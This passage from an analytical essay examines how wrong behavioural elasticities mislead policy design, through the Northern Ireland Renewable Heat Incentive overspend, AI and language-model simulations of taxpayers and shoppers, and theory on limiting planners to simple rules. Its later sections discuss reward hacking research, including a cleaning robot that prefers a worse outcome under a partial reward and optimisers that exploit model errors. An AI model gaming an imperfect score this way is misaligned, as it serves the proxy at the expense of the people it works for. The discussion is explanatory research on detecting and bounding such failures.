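| December 2015 to March 2016 | 324 | £185 million |

The department closed the scheme to new applicants on 29 February 2016. The total forecast of £1.15 billion was a worst case. Over the five years from 2016–17 to 2020–21, the department expected to exceed its funding from the UK Treasury by about £140 million if nothing changed, and the excess would have to come out of Northern Ireland's general budget.

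The Northern Ireland Audit Office calculated what a typical 99 kW boiler could earn at the 6.4p tariff that applied by 2015. An owner who replaced an oil boiler and used the new one for 60 hours a week would have made an annual return of 30%, compared with 10% in Great Britain. Running it day and night raised the return to 82% in Northern Ireland but lowered it to 7% in Great Britain. An owner who heated an empty building around the clock could have made £19,000 a year in Northern Ireland but would have lost £14,000 in Great Britain.

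### Warnings and discovery

In June 2012 Ofgem, the energy regulator that was to run the scheme, warned the department that it needed cost controls. The following month an Ofgem employee, Oliver More, wrote in an internal email that leaving out tiering would make abuse and wasted heat more likely. Nobody passed his warning to the department.

Janette O'Hagan, whose company sold energy-saving equipment, contacted the minister in August 2013 and met officials that October. By her account, she told them that the flat rate gave businesses no reason to save heat, and they replied that "people would not do this". She wrote again in May and June 2014. In March 2015 she described a firm that had explained to a client how to pay off a boiler in two years instead of three, by running it for 168 hours a week when the client needed 40. An official answered that the department might introduce tiering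 later to control the budget. The RHI Inquiry found that the officials then in charge did not properly understand how tiering could prevent waste until the summer of 2015.

Businesses in the heating market found the flaw within a few weeks. Officials told the inquiry that they did not properly appreciate that existing owners' tariffs exceeded their fuel costs until the Audit Office published its report in July 2016, over three and a half years after the launch and more than four years after CEPA had put both figures in one document. A later Audit Office account dates the discovery to early 2015, still more than two years after the launch.

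### Which errors concerned behaviour?

The main behavioural error was to assume that owners would run their boilers for the same number of hours whatever the scheme paid, an elasticity of zero. This does little harm while the tariff is below the cost of fuel, because an owner loses money on every unit of unneeded heat. Once the tariff exceeds that cost, only the boiler's capacity limits the profitable hours. An elasticity measured at a lower tariff would not have revealed this jump in use. At CEPA's assumed load factor, a 99 kW boiler would have collected about £8,800 a year at the 2015 tariff, compared with £51,270 in the Audit Office's example of nearly continuous use.

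Officials also failed to anticipate how the rules would affect the choice of boiler and the timing of applications. By January 2015 more than half of all applications were for 99 kW boilers, just small enough for the higher tariff. CEPA had warned that applicants might choose the size and number of their boilers to get that tariff. The rush before November 2015 was a response to the announcement of a lower rate.

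Many poultry farms, however, needed heat for far more than 1,490 hours a year, so the scheme would have overpaid them even if they had not changed their heating. The error was a wrong description of the users, though incentives made it worse because the heaviest users had the most to gain from joining. The Audit Office accepted that running a boiler almost continuously in place of an oil one could be within the spirit of the scheme. It had received allegations of abuse but had no prima facie evidence of fraud.

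Failing to compare 5.9p with 4.39p was an arithmetic error that could have been avoided without estimating behaviour. CEPA's calculation contained other mistakes. One of its directors accepted that the figures in its tables should have produced a tariff of 6.6p, so correcting the arithmetic alone would have made the subsidy even more generous.

The remaining failures were administrative. The department never carried out the review it had planned for January 2014, and after several staff changes it forgot to renew the finance ministry's approval, which expired in March 2015. As a result, £11.9 million of spending in 2015–16 had no valid approval. The Audit Office criticised the lack of viable cost controls and could not confirm that the £30.5 million paid out that year had served its intended purpose. The RHI Inquiry attributed most of what went wrong to errors and omissions that accumulated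 over time.

The scheme differs from the tree example in one respect, because its 5.9p tariff came from a cost calculation rather than a low elasticity. But the target did put pressure on the rate. When CEPA's May 2011 draft showed that no option would reach 10% renewable heat, an official asked whether other tariffs or a 15% return would. The belief that owners would not waste heat then made a tariff above the fuel cost seem safe.

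### Payments based on past use

The department extended tiering to existing owners in 2017, and the UK Parliament cut the tariffs sharply in 2019. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* finds that the heat eligible for payment fell by about 36% between the first three months of 2017 and the same months of 2021. This suggests that owners responded to the tariff, but it does not measure how much of the earlier heat was waste, because some owners may have gone back to oil. The scheme overspent by £27 million in 2016–17 and underspent by £26 million in 2020–21. In 2023 the Court of Appeal pressed the government to find a permanent solution.

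The Committee for the Economy's *Report on the Committee Stage of the RHI (Closure of Non-Domestic Scheme) Bill* (2026) sets out a plan under which the department will pay owners according to the heat they produced between 2017 and 2019. For the most common boilers, the department estimated an extra cost of £7,940 a year compared with oil and divided this by 130,175 kWh, which gives 6.1p per kWh for the first 1,314 hours. The rate for further hours is 1.7p per kWh, up to a limit. Payments fall in steps if an owner's current use drops well below the past level, but burning more fuel than before earns nothing extra. The Northern Ireland Assembly approved the final legislation in September 2026 (4ni, *Assembly Approves Final Step To Close Non-Domestic RHI Scheme*, 2026).

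## How wrong are the elasticities of simulated populations?

Simulated populations can have elasticities several times too high or too low, and the available tests show no consistent direction of error. In some simulators, an equation fixes the elasticity. In others, it emerges from training or from a language model's answers, and designers can learn its value only by trying several prices or tax rates and measuring the response.

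### Elasticities set by an equation

Zheng and colleagues first tested the AI Economist in a one-step economy, in which 100 agents each decide once how much to work. An agent with an hourly wage of w earns wl for l hours of work. Its utility is its income after tax and grant, minus c × l^3.5 for the effort of working. Doubling the hours makes the effort term about 11 times as large.

Under a flat tax at rate t, one more hour brings in (1 − t)w and adds 3.5c × l^2.5 to the effort cost. The agent works up to the point where the two are equal:

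(1 − t)w = 3.5c × l^2.5.

Hours are therefore proportional to (1 − t)^(1/2.5), or (1 − t)^0.4. If the take-home share rises by 1%, hours and earnings rise by about 0.4%, so the elasticity is 0.4. More generally, an exponent of d gives an elasticity of 1/(d − 1). The grant does not affect hours because an extra dollar adds the same utility for rich and poor agents.

| Effort exponent | Elasticity | Revenue-maximising flat rate |
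|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 21 | 0.05 | 95% |

So an exponent of 11 would produce the 91% tax in the opening example. If real people had an elasticity of 0.4, a planner using that exponent would lose about a fifth of the attainable revenue. The reverse mistake would lose about 12%.

A simulated population can match real incomes even if its exponent is wrong. Earnings in this model are proportional to w^(1 + e), where e is the elasticity, so an agent with twice the wage earns 2.6 times as much with an exponent of 3.5 and 2.1 times as much with an exponent of 11. A programmer can make up for the difference by spreading the wages more widely and lowering c. The two populations then have identical incomes under today's flat tax, but the appropriate rate is 71% with an exponent of 3.5 and 91% with an exponent of 11.

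Zheng and colleagues used no outside data sets. Their exponent was a modelling choice, although it implies an elasticity at the top of the range that Piketty and Saez give for most estimates for real people. In the one-step economy, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule and welfare as Saez's formula. This is good evidence that the planner can find the best tax for its simulated agents, but it would presumably have done so with an exponent of 11 as well.

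### Elasticities that emerge from training

The larger experiments took place in Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated world in which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. An agent earns between 10 and 30 coins for building a house, depending on its skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The agents learn by trial and error which actions raise their utility. Low-skilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them to high-skilled agents, who built the houses.

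The programmers did not set an elasticity directly. Zheng and colleagues argue that the method therefore avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that relationships estimated from past data can change when policy changes. The agents do adapt to each new tax, but how strongly they react still depends on numbers the programmers chose, such as the effort needed to build a house, which is ten times that of gathering. The programmers adjusted the agents' skills and the effort each task takes until incomes had roughly the shape of the US distribution in 2018, but did not adjust them to match how Americans respond to taxes.

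To measure the elasticity, they trained agents under a range of fixed flat taxes and recorded total income at each rate. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of total income against the logarithm of the take-home share. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal percentage changes, so the slope is the elasticity. With four agents, it was about 0.87.

The researchers also tried different elasticities in Saez's formula, trained agents under each resulting tax schedule and compared the welfare scores. An elasticity of about 3 worked best, whether they scored welfare as a sum of utilities with more weight on the poor or as equality multiplied by productivity. The flat tax rate that maximises revenue is 53% if the elasticity is 0.87 and 25% if it is 3.

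Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to trading. When they raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled agent earned enough to pay it. That agent then bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents lost income. Saez's formula leaves out this loss because it treats each person's response as independent.

Trading can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also traded in the flat-tax runs. The slope of 0.87 already includes the income lost through trade when everyone's tax rises together, though not the effect of taxing one bracket alone. Tax avoidance may account for some of the rest. Under some schedules with several brackets, agents learned to earn a lot in one year and little in another, so that more of their income fell into low-tax brackets. They have no reason to do this under a flat tax, so the regression could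 not measure it. The value of 3 therefore partly corrects for what the formula omits. For a designer who can set only a flat tax, 0.87 may be the better value to use.

The agents' utility function may also help explain their elasticity. It values income with diminishing returns, governed by a parameter η of 0.23, and subtracts effort in proportion to the work done. An agent that could work as long as it liked at a fixed wage, with no grant, would have an elasticity of (1 − η)/η, or about 3.3. The agents in Gather-Trade-Build have limited time and must find or buy their materials, which probably reduces their response, so the closeness to 3 may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that a single parameter can strongly influence an elasticity that seems to emerge by itself.

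Both 0.87 and 3 describe the same four computer programs. The gap between them arises entirely within the simulator, so we can't use it to judge how either number compares with the elasticity of real people. But it shows that a designer can misjudge the right input for a tax formula even with complete control over the population and as many experiments as the budget allows.

Training can also distort how agents respond to tax. The researchers introduced effort costs gradually, because agents that faced them in full from the start could settle on doing nothing. They also capped tax rates early in training, since very high taxes discouraged the agents from improving. An agent that has stopped working because its training failed could easily be mistaken for one that is very sensitive to tax.

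The AI planner's schedule did better than the Saez tax even when the Saez tax used its best elasticity. The planner's advantage in the utility-based score was 8% with four agents and 2% with ten. In an earlier version of the project, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested an AI-designed tax with people paid to play the game through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In simulation, the AI taxes had improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez tax. With human players, the trade-off was about the same under both taxes, although the AI tax did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to the poor. The test compared outcomes, which can be similar even if people respond to taxes more or less strongly than the agents do.

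### Language models with a written utility function

The workers in the LLM Economist are language models, but Karten and colleagues give them a utility function much like those above. Each worker receives its past results in words, along with advice such as to work more because its utility fell when it cut its hours. The language model is in effect searching for the hours that maximise its utility function, so if it searches well, that function determines the elasticity.

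The formula combines diminishing returns to income, set by η, with an effort exponent d. A worker who optimises perfectly and receives no grant has an elasticity of (1 − η)/(d − 1 + η). With d = 3.5, raising η from 0 to 0.5 lowers the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.17, and at η = 1 it is zero. Economists often choose η to represent how much less an extra dollar matters to the rich, but in this model that choice also changes how people respond to tax.

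In another version of the simulation, the language model also judges whether each worker's persona would be satisfied with its taxes. A dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. One entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 was satisfied because he kept 68 cents of the next dollar, just above his target of 65 cents. Under this kind of rule, a small tax change can matter a lot near the target and hardly at all elsewhere. The size of the penalty was again a design choice, intended to make a mismatch of one tax bracket halve a worker's utility.

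The paper's abstract reports welfare gains over Saez's solutions, but in its main tax comparison the Saez schedules raised welfare more. With seven brackets and dissatisfied workers, the language-model planner raised welfare by 93% over the US tax schedule, and the Saez version by 114%. Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity for this case. Instead, they varied the planner's schedule along a grid and kept the best result, so the "Saez" schedule was a refinement of the planner's. With three brackets and the plain utility function, they estimated elasticities from small changes around the planner's schedule, and the Saez formula again produced higher welfare.

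These contests measure how well each method serves the simulated workers, so neither method would have scored worse if those workers responded to tax five times as strongly as people do. The paper gives no value for the workers' elasticity and does not compare their responses with those of human taxpayers.

### Language models without one

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of a utility function to decide how much each of 50 simulated households works. Each household has a name, age, home city and job. Every month the model receives a household's savings and expected income, along with prices and tax rates, and outputs the household's willingness to work as a number between 0 and 1. The elasticity comes from what the model has learned about work and taxes, and from the wording of the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to pay attention to the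 tax rates because they may have changed, which could itself strengthen the response to taxes.

A second language model sets the tax rates for seven brackets, with instructions to build the society it considers best. Wang and colleagues compared this planner with the US federal schedule, a Saez tax and no tax over 120 simulated months, scoring each system by multiplying equality by productivity. The planner did about as well as the Saez and US taxes for the first 40 months and better than both in the long run.

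The Saez baseline may have been faulty. The paper prints the general formula for the tax rate as

((1 − G) + ezg)/(1 + eg),

where z is income, G is the share of people who earn less, g is the density of people at that income and e is the elasticity. As e grows, this rate approaches z, the income itself, when it should fall towards zero. For any income above a dollar, the printed formula sets higher taxes on people who respond more. If the simulation used it in this form, the planner's victory was not over Saez's theory.

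The results without taxes in *TaxAgent* are just as odd. Productivity was lower than under any of the three tax systems, and unemployment was above 10%, compared with 2% to 5% with taxes. In the AI Economist, the case without taxes produced the highest total income of all the systems. The two projects define productivity differently (*TaxAgent* uses average wealth), but the unemployment figure measures how much work households supply. Taken at face value, households worked less when they could keep everything they earned, which would mean a negative elasticity. But wages, prices and interest rates also differed between the runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tax.

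### Comparisons with human choices

Researchers have compared language models with people more often on purchases than on taxes. The study closest to the subsidies in the previous section is *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025), which looks at home heating. It used a survey in which 561 people in the UK chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump. The options differed in features such as purchase price, running cost and the terms of a support loan. Further questions covered insulation and ownership. The researchers gave four language models information about each person, such as earlier choices, income and attitudes, and asked the models to predict that person's next choice.

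The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Wang and colleagues still consider this too low for practical use. In one test with full personal information, DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% and the other three models scored between 38% and 47%. DeepSeek-R1's score in that test was only 63% for people on low incomes, a group that many subsidies aim to help. All four models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better.

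GPT-3.5 was biased against the less energy-efficient options. The researchers suggest this may be because its developers tried to make it give socially desirable answers. A planner using this model could overestimate how many people would install heat pumps, but this bias doesn't show whether the model also exaggerates the effect of a cheaper loan. A simulated buyer who always picks the heat pump would inflate predicted uptake, but its elasticity would be zero because a cheaper loan wouldn't change its choice. The human answers were also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they have to pay.

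Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, used the clothing chain H&M's online sales from 2018 and 2019 of 100 popular trouser products, each sold at five or more prices. GPT-5-mini played 50 types of customer and gave the probability that each would buy a product at each price. In one example, a frequent buyer's probability of buying was 95% at $11.99 and 64% at $19.99, an average elasticity of about 0.8.

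A purchase probability of 95% is far too high for someone browsing a web shop, so a designer has to scale the model's answers down, and different ways of doing this can support very different prices. Suppose that only 4.75% of visitors should buy at $11.99. One method assumes that 95% of visitors have no interest in the product at any price. The probability at $19.99 is then scaled down in the same proportion, to 3.2%, and the elasticity stays at 0.8. Another method subtracts a constant from the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying). It also gives 4.75% at $11.99, but less than 0.5% at $19.99, which is an elasticity of about 4.5.

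Huang and Wang fitted both kinds of adjustment to sales data, along with a factor that stretches or compresses the log-odds. They trained on 60 products and tested on the other 40. Adjusting only the uninterested visitors and the mix of customer types gave forecasts that missed daily sales by 1.44 items on average, no better than a statistical model that used the same descriptions and images. Adjusting the log-odds as well reduced the error modestly, to 1.38. The study does not report an elasticity.

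Its pricing experiment has the same limitation as the tax contests. The researchers treated one fitted simulator as the truth, generated artificial sales records from it and trained a second simulator on them. With 73 records, the second simulator chose prices that earned over 90% of the attainable revenue. The method evidently needs little data when its assumptions hold, but real customers might respond differently from both simulators.

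### Training on real transactions

Another approach is to train the language model itself on purchases. Wu, Liu and Deng (2026) did this in *MALLES*, with records covering 119,252 customers and 3,361 product categories. For three categories of household goods, the table shows how well the models predicted which product a customer bought, and their proportional error in predicting the quantity.

| Training data | Correct product | Error in quantity |
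|---|---|---|
| General text only | 15% to 25% | 96% to 99% |
| All product categories | 48% to 55% | 43% to 56% |
| The tested category only | 56% to 61% | 24% to 49% |

Training on real purchases clearly helped, even when most of the data came from other categories. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns price elasticity, but their tests do not measure it. The model's input includes each customer's past purchases. If a household buys two packs of wipes every month at $5, a model that repeats last month's order will predict its purchases perfectly. That model has an elasticity of zero, but a test cannot detect the error until the price changes.

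The researchers describe a penalty that might even weaken the simulated response to prices. To make the simulation more stable, it penalises decisions that change when inputs, such as prices, change slightly. This reduces random variation in the answers, but it also discourages the small reactions that real customers have to small price changes.

### Why the direction of error varies

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) presents no new data but collects findings about how language models differ from human consumers. The differences it describes would push a simulated elasticity in opposite directions. Language models are more easily swayed than people by nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, so a simulation might exaggerate the effect of a subsidy that the prompt describes prominently. Language models have also shown less patience than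 people when choosing between money now and money later. Impatient simulated owners would undervalue a scheme like the Renewable Heat Incentive, which paid out over 20 years, and a designer with an uptake target would then set the tariff too high.

Reusens and colleagues also cite evidence that language models make more uniform choices than people. Too little variety can cause errors in both directions within one simulation. Suppose a product costs $30, and the maximum prices that 1,000 people would pay for it are spread evenly between $10 and $30. Their simulated counterparts' maximum prices have the right average but all fall between $19 and $21.

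| Target | Subsidy needed for real buyers | Subsidy chosen with the simulation | Real buyers at the chosen subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 buyers | $5.00 | $9.50 | 475 |
| 750 buyers | $15.00 | $10.50 | 525 |

For the small target, the subsidy is almost twice as large as necessary, because no simulated person buys until the price falls to $21. For the large target, it is too small, because nearly all the simulated people start buying as the price falls another $2. Because the errors go in opposite directions, the designer could not correct this simulator by multiplying its elasticity by a constant. *HouseholdBench* found a similar mixture of errors in survey answers.

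### What calibration can fix

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until it matches human data. It is easiest where an equation fixes the elasticity. A designer who trusts a human estimate of 0.25 can reproduce it by setting the effort exponent to 5, but still has to choose among human estimates that disagree widely. With trained agents, a designer could change the penalty on effort and repeat the flat-tax regression until the slope matches. The same regression would work on language-model workers, and would at least reveal an elasticity that was negative or only 0.05 before a planner used it.

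Sales or tax records can correct a language model's simulated response to prices or tax rates only if those prices or rates varied in the records. Even then, the estimated elasticity can be wrong if sellers changed prices in response to demand. For example, shops often discount clothes that are selling badly, so sales can stay low despite the discount, which makes the estimated elasticity too low. Trials that assign prices at random avoid this problem.

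Records also cover a limited range. Huang and Wang restricted their simulator to prices that H&M had charged for each product, but a tax planner that may choose any rate from 0% to 100% can go outside the range of the records. A simulated population could match every observed response to a tax between 25% and 35% and still be badly wrong at 91%.

A calibrated language model may not stay calibrated after an update. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that updates can substantially shift which products a model's simulated shoppers prefer. A designer who switches to a newer model would need to measure its elasticity again, even if it is better at most other tasks.

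## Does restricting the class of rules limit the damage in theory?

Restricting a planner to simple rules does not reliably limit the damage from a wrong elasticity. Shrinking the class of rules cannot raise the theoretical upper bound on the loss, but that bound is often too high to rule out large losses, and the actual loss can rise.

### A bound on the realised loss

Write W(d) for the true welfare under a rule d, and S(d) for its welfare in the simulation. Let x be the rule in the class with the highest true welfare, and let y be the rule the planner chooses because it has the highest simulated welfare. The realised loss is

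W(x) − W(y) = [W(x) − S(x)] + [S(x) − S(y)] + [S(y) − W(y)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no rule in the class scores higher than y. If S and W differ by at most G for every rule in the class, neither of the other brackets can exceed G, so the realised loss is at most 2G. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) uses this argument for rules that decide who receives a treatment, such as a place on a job-training programme.

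In the opening example, x is the 67% tax and y is the 91% tax. The simulation overstates the grant by $8,000 at 67% and by $20,700 at 91%, and it scores the 91% tax $6,100 higher. The three brackets are therefore −$8,000, −$6,100 and $20,700, which add up to the realised loss of $6,600.

The formal case for restriction is that removing rules from a class cannot increase G, the largest gap among the rules that remain, so it cannot raise the bound. But G falls only if the restriction removes the rules with the largest gaps. A planner limited to flat taxes can still choose a rate of 99%, where the simulation overstates the grant by about $26,450, more than at any other rate. The bound therefore permits a loss of about $52,900, although no flat tax could fund a real grant of more than $23,000.

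The actual loss can rise even while the bound stays the same. Suppose a planner has three tax schedules to choose from.

| Schedule | Real grant | Simulated grant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Second | $19,000 | $22,000 | $3,000 |
| Third | $12,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 |

The planner picks the second schedule and loses $1,000. If the government rules out that schedule as too complicated, the planner picks the third and loses $8,000. The bound is $12,000 in both cases.

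### What the bound measures

Kitagawa and Tetenov use the bound to study sampling noise. Their S is an average over a random sample of n people, so the gap between S and W shrinks as the sample grows. They prove that the expected loss is at most proportional to √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension of the rule class. The VC dimension is the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way.

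For example, the class of rules that treat everyone below some income threshold has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can include or exclude any one person, but they can never treat only the richer of two people. A class that scores people on nine characteristics and treats those above a cut-off has a VC dimension of 10, so its bound is about three times as high with the same data. Kitagawa and Tetenov also show that no other method can make the worst-case loss shrink faster.

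This is a good reason to prefer simple rules when data are scarce, but a simpler rule does not correct a misspecified elasticity.

The bound also leaves out what a richer class of rules could gain, as Kitagawa and Tetenov acknowledge, because it compares the chosen rule only with others in the same class. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests asking what the designer would do with unlimited resources. The best simple rule is the right benchmark if the policymaker would still permit only simple rules; otherwise, the designer should compare the result with the best rule of any kind.

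### Steps between two peaks

For a one-parameter rule, suppose that true and simulated welfare each rise to a single peak and then fall, with the true peak at rate p and the simulated peak at a higher rate q. Raising the rate from p towards q moves it closer to the simulated peak but further past the true one, so simulated welfare rises while true welfare falls. Every step from p towards q therefore exploits the model error. If q is below p, the same is true of every step downwards from p to q.

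A revenue-maximising flat tax meets these conditions when the elasticity is constant, because t(1 − t)^e has a single peak at 1/(1 + e). Any error in the estimated elasticity separates the planner's estimated peak from the true one. In the opening example, a planner that raises the rate gradually from 30% increases the real grant for the first 37 percentage points and reduces it for the next 24. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in AI systems that maximise an imperfect score: true performance first improves along with the score and then collapses.

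The reform may still be an improvement overall, since the real grant is $16,400 at 91% and $15,000 at the original 30%. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) look for faults in a score by asking people to compare optimised behaviour with a reference policy's. They mention tax policy as a possible use. People who compared only the grants at 91% and 30% would prefer 91% and miss the $6,600 loss.

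The single-peak assumption can fail when people differ. Suppose one group has an elasticity of 5 and another 0.1, and the first would earn five times as much as the second without tax. Total revenue peaks at a tax rate near 29%, falls until about 41% and then climbs to a second, higher peak near 91%. A planner that overshoots the first peak may therefore raise more revenue than it would have at that peak.

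A wrong model can identify the best policy and still rank the others wrongly. In the tree example, when the government only wants farmers to take the flood benefit into account, the best subsidy is $10 for any elasticity. Suppose the true elasticity is 1 and the simulated one is 0.2, and compare subsidies of $5 and $15.50. In the simulation, $15.50 is slightly better, because it falls short of the best result by $152 a year instead of $167. In reality it is worse, with a shortfall of about $1,510 instead of $1,250. An optimiser that can choose $10 will do so and lose nothing, so the wrong ranking matters only if $10 is not an option.

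### Reward hacking and wrong models

Skalse and colleagues study wrong goals rather than wrong predictions. In their setting, a policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation, and a reward function scores the results. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the first function but lower under the second.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a worse result to a better one. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (worth 1) to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). Whether it is safe to leave details out of a goal therefore depends on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

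*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition to models of the environment. Here the goal is correct but the predictions may be wrong, as with a tax planner who has a wrong elasticity. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies oppositely.

The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking with a correct model and a wrong goal. The flat tax illustrates how wrong that goal can be. Under the formula for the best flat rate, a planner that knows the true elasticity is 0.5 would choose a 91% rate only if g, the income-weighted average of people's welfare weights, were −4, which means counting each dollar taxpayers lost as a gain of four dollars.

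### Why more freedom makes exploitation unavoidable

Both papers prove an impossibility result for policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it. On such a set, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies the same. The 2026 paper proves the same result for any two models of the environment.

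For example, suppose that raising group A's tax rate by one point adds $300 to the simulated grant but only $100 to the real one, while raising group B's rate by one point adds $100 in the simulation and $300 in reality. The simulation correctly predicts that either increase would raise the grant. But if the planner raises A's rate by a point and lowers B's by a point, the grant rises by $200 in the simulation and falls by $200 in reality.

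The general proof has the same structure. At any policy, each model has a direction of steepest improvement. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy improves the outcome under one model and worsens it under the other. To rule out such changes, the directions must agree wherever they exist. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies, and the two models then rank every policy identically.

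Limiting the planner to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. It also applies if the agent must choose one action nearly all the time in each situation, as long as the agent can still vary the probabilities somewhat.

### Why the theorem does not cover one-parameter rules

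A one-parameter class of rules is a curve through the space of policies and contains no open subset of it. The planner can only raise or lower that parameter, so it cannot raise the rate for A while lowering the rate for B. The proof relies on such a trade, which requires at least two independent directions. If both models imply that the rate should be higher, a small increase improves the outcome under both, even if the size of the gain differs.

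The theorem therefore does not establish whether a one-parameter rule is exploitable or safe. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without open subsets, one of which permits a safe simplification of the reward function while another does not. The argument above shows directly that rules with two different single peaks are exploitable, because every step between the peaks is an exploitation.

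*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* illustrates both possibilities with a one-parameter family of policies. An agent moves among three situations and earns a reward whenever it is in the first. In every situation, it takes the first of two actions with the same probability θ. Under the paper's reference model, the policy's value rises steadily with θ.

The paper compares this model with four alternatives. In one, the agent's actions make no difference, so every θ has the same value and no ranking can be reversed. Another mixes the reference model's predictions with 30% random movement. Its predictions are wrong, but value still rises with θ, so it ranks all the policies correctly. The last two are exploitable. Under one, value falls as θ rises to about 0.3, and under the other it falls over the whole range. A one-parameter restriction can therefore make a wrong model harmless, but only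 if the error does not change the direction in which the planner should move.

### Finite menus and straight lines

A government might limit the planner to a short menu of rates instead of a continuous range. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has a safe proxy, meaning a different reward function that distinguishes between at least some of the policies and never reverses the true ranking. The 2026 paper adds a condition that the theorem needs, about policies that lie on a line.

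The result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a designer will find it. The planner in the opening example, given a menu of 21 flat taxes spaced five percentage points apart, chooses 90%. The actual grant is then about $17,000, compared with $23,000 at 65%, so the menu reduces the realised loss only from $6,600 to about $6,000.

The guarantee for rewards does not carry over to models of the environment. The 2026 paper shows this with two situations and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both situations, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns it in only one. The three policies keep the same order whatever a model assumes about movement between the situations, so no model can give a different but compatible ranking. This counterexample is harmless because no model can rank these policies wrongly, but the paper leaves open which finite sets of policies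 are safe.

The added condition concerns visit counts, which measure how often a policy leads to each combination of situation and action, with later visits given less weight. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that combination. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, value changes at a constant rate along it. Every reward function then ranks the policies in one order, in the opposite order, or all equally. Two non-trivial reward functions that rank the policies differently must therefore rank them in opposite orders, so they are always hackable.

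The tree subsidy has the same structure when farmers ignore prices. In that case, a planner that gives farmers a welfare weight of 1.35 when the true weight is 1.25 ranks every pair of subsidies in the wrong order and chooses the largest allowed subsidy instead of zero. A simpler rule gives no protection here because the objective has no turning point.

The flat tax doesn't fit this case. Its revenue is not linear in the rate because people respond to the rate, so two elasticities can imply the same ranking for some pairs of rates and opposite rankings for others.

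### Counting only large reversals

Under the strict definition, a harmless error counts as much as a disastrous one. If the true elasticity is 0.25 and the simulated one is 0.26, the planner sets a rate of 79.4% instead of 80%. With the $15,000 grant at 30% from the opening example, the mistake costs about $5 per person. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. They also stress that a hackable reward function does not guarantee hacking, since an optimiser may never encounter the pair of policies concerned.

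The 2026 paper therefore introduces a threshold, ε, and calls two models ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. The 67% and 91% taxes in the opening example are such a pair for any ε below $6,100. The paper's two exploitable examples have thresholds of about 0.3 and 2, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10.

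The relaxed definition leads to a positive guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per period and the effective planning horizon is h periods. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any next outcome. The values that the models assign to a policy then differ by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

and the models cannot be ε-exploitable unless B exceeds ε. The reasoning resembles that behind the bound on realised loss. To reverse a ranking by more than ε in both directions, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if neither is larger than ε.

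With an error of 1% per period, B is about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 when the horizon is 10, and about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the horizon is 100. The paper constructs a case that reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter formula holds in general. The guarantee is stronger when the model is more accurate and the horizon is shorter. It applies to every policy set, simple or complex, so restricting the form of the rule does not strengthen it.

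### One tax rate or two

Whether a restriction helps depends on how an error about one group affects everyone else. Suppose groups A and B would each earn a total income of 1 without tax, and a planner wants to maximise revenue. Group A's true elasticity is 1, but the simulation puts it at 0.1. The simulated elasticity for group B is correct. The planner can either set a separate rate for each group or is restricted to one common rate.

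| B's elasticity | Rule | Rate for A | Rate for B | Revenue raised | Best revenue with this rule | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Common rate | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.508 | 0.620 | 18% |
| 0.5 | Separate rates | 90.9% | 66.7% | 0.468 | 0.635 | 26% |
| 2 | Common rate | 88.4% | 88.4% | 0.114 | 0.385 | 70% |
| 2 | Separate rates | 90.9% | 33.3% | 0.231 | 0.398 | 42% |

If B's elasticity is 0.5, the restriction helps. The correct information about B lowers the common rate to about 81%, which reduces the effect of the error about A. Revenue from A rises from 0.08 to 0.15 because A's tax is closer to its true best rate of 50%. B is taxed above its best rate, but revenue from B falls only from 0.38 to 0.35.

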